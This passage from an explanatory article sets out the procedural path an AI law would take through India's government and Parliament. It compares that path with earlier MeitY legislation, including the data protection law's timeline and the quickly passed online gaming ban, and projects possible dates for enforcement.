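The Cabinet must then approve the bill and settle any disputes between ministries. A bill that gave a new body power over banks' AI systems could spend months at this stage, while one confined to deepfakes on social media would probably pass through quickly.

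### From introduction to enforcement

A minister can introduce an ordinary bill in either house. Members debate its general purpose, then consider it clause by clause and vote on amendments, and then vote on the whole text. The second house repeats the process. The bill needs only a simple majority of the members present and voting in each house. The government won a much harder vote on 1 December, when the Lok Sabha passed a constitutional amendment by 363 votes to 166. It should therefore have little trouble passing an AI bill that its own side supports.

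Committee review is optional. The presiding officer of a house can send a bill to one of Parliament's permanent committees, or the houses can set up a joint committee. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology is the obvious choice for an AI bill, since it called for a comprehensive AI law in its March 2026 report. Its members would probably support a statute but might want a broader one than ministers proposed. They could take evidence in private from companies and civil-liberties groups, which would help with a technical bill, but the government would not have to accept their advice.

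An unfinished bill carries over from one session to the next. It lapses if it is pending in the Lok Sabha when the house is dissolved for a general election, and the next election is due by 2029. A bill introduced in 2027 would therefore have time for committee review, but one introduced late in 2028 might not.

After both houses pass the bill, it goes to the president, who can assent or return it once for reconsideration. If the houses pass it again, the president must assent. The bill then becomes an Act, but companies may not have new duties yet. Indian Acts often let the government choose when each part takes effect, and many of their provisions cannot work without rules. For example, an AI Act might require developers to report "serious incidents" but leave MeitY to define the term and set the reporting deadline.

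### The data protection law

MeitY has taken one major technology law, the data protection law, through all these steps. That process spans almost ten years, from the first committee to the date when the law's main duties are due to apply.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | MeitY appoints an expert committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge |
| July 2018 | The committee submits its report and a draft bill |
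| 11 December 2019 | The government introduces a bill, which goes to a joint committee of both houses |
| 16 December 2021 | The joint committee reports |
| 3 August 2022 | Vaishnaw withdraws the bill |
| 18 November 2022 | MeitY publishes a new draft for comment |
| 3 August 2023 | Vaishnaw introduces the new bill |
| 7 and 9 August 2023 | The Lok Sabha and then the Rajya Sabha pass it |
| 11 August 2023 | The president assents |
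| 3 January 2025 | MeitY publishes draft rules |
| 13 November 2025 | MeitY notifies the final rules and starts to bring the Act into force |
| May 2027 | The main duties on companies are due to apply |

The successful bill took eight days from introduction to assent, and nearly all the delay came before or after that. The joint committee spent two years on the first bill, partly during the pandemic, and recommended 81 amendments. The government then started again with a shorter text. The long list of amendments suggests that the first bill was not ready, though the government could also reasonably conclude that committees are slow.

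The wait after the Act passed is harder to excuse, because the government controlled the timing. It took 27 months to issue the rules, which the law firm B&P (2026) called a "considerable delay". The government can also shorten a timetable when it wants to. Nishith Desai Associates, another law firm, reports that MeitY indicated in private meetings that it might speed up the rollout.

The AI law need not take as long as the data protection law did. India had no general data protection statute to build on in 2017, and that law had to cover almost every organisation in the country, including the government. An AI law limited to the developers of the most capable models would affect far fewer organisations. But one that covered every sector would raise the same disputes over exemptions for the state and the cost to small firms, as well as the problem of dividing liability among companies.

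### Two projects that stalled

The Digital India Act never reached Parliament. While the proposal stalled, MeitY kept amending the rules under the IT Act, the law the proposal was meant to replace. This may be the more worrying precedent for supporters of an AI statute, because each time MeitY deals with an urgent problem through rules, as it did with deepfakes in February 2026, it has less reason to finish the harder work of writing a bill.

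The government's work on copyright has stalled at an earlier stage. The commerce ministry set up an eight-member committee on 28 April 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *DPIIT releases draft policy on AI and copyright* (2025), and released the first part of its working paper that December. The committee said the second part would follow in two months, but it was still not ready on 4 October 2026, about eight months after it was due, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

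A different ministry leads on copyright, so the missed date is a poor guide to how MeitY works. The date was also optimistic from the start, since the extended comment period on the first paper did not end until 6 February. Still, the copyright committee fell months behind even though it had members, a defined subject and a finished first paper. Vaishnaw promised a paper on a much wider subject in half the time. A delay of one month is therefore quite ordinary and weak evidence that the government has lost interest in a law.

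### What could make an AI law faster

MeitY was slow in these three cases, but it has also produced a law quickly. On 19 August 2025, the Cabinet approved MeitY's bill to ban online games played for money. Vaishnaw introduced it the next day, and the Lok Sabha passed it within hours. The Rajya Sabha passed it on 21 August, and the president assented on 22 August. MeitY had not published the draft for comment, and gaming companies soon challenged the Act in court.

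The gaming law passed quickly because ministers had agreed on a simple ban and were willing to skip consultation. The bills that Parliament approved in early December 2026 also moved quickly in their final stages, though people had been arguing about their subject for much longer. An AI law could pass at a similar pace if it were narrow, perhaps with a duty to report dangerous capabilities and serious failures. A serious attack on an Indian bank might create enough urgency for ministers to agree on such a law.

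Parliament's calendar would not be much of an obstacle. *Crucial bills lined up for winter session in December first week* (Nair, 2026) reports that a new session needs at least 14 days' notice. When Parliament is not sitting, the government can ask the president to issue an ordinance, a temporary law that expires six weeks after Parliament meets again unless the houses replace it with an Act. An ordinance would suit a short emergency measure better than a new system of testing and liability, and it would make little sense after a promise to consult.

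MeitY could save more time by preparing the rules alongside the bill. Suppose it publishes the paper in January 2027, takes comments for two months, and has a draft bill ready by the end of May. After 30 days of further comment and Cabinet approval, the minister could introduce the bill in the monsoon session, which usually begins in July. If neither house sent it to a committee, India could have an AI Act in August 2027.

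If MeitY then took 27 months to issue the rules and gave companies another 18 months to prepare, as it did for data protection, the main duties would begin in May 2031. If it issued the rules in six months and gave companies a year to prepare, those duties would begin in February 2029.
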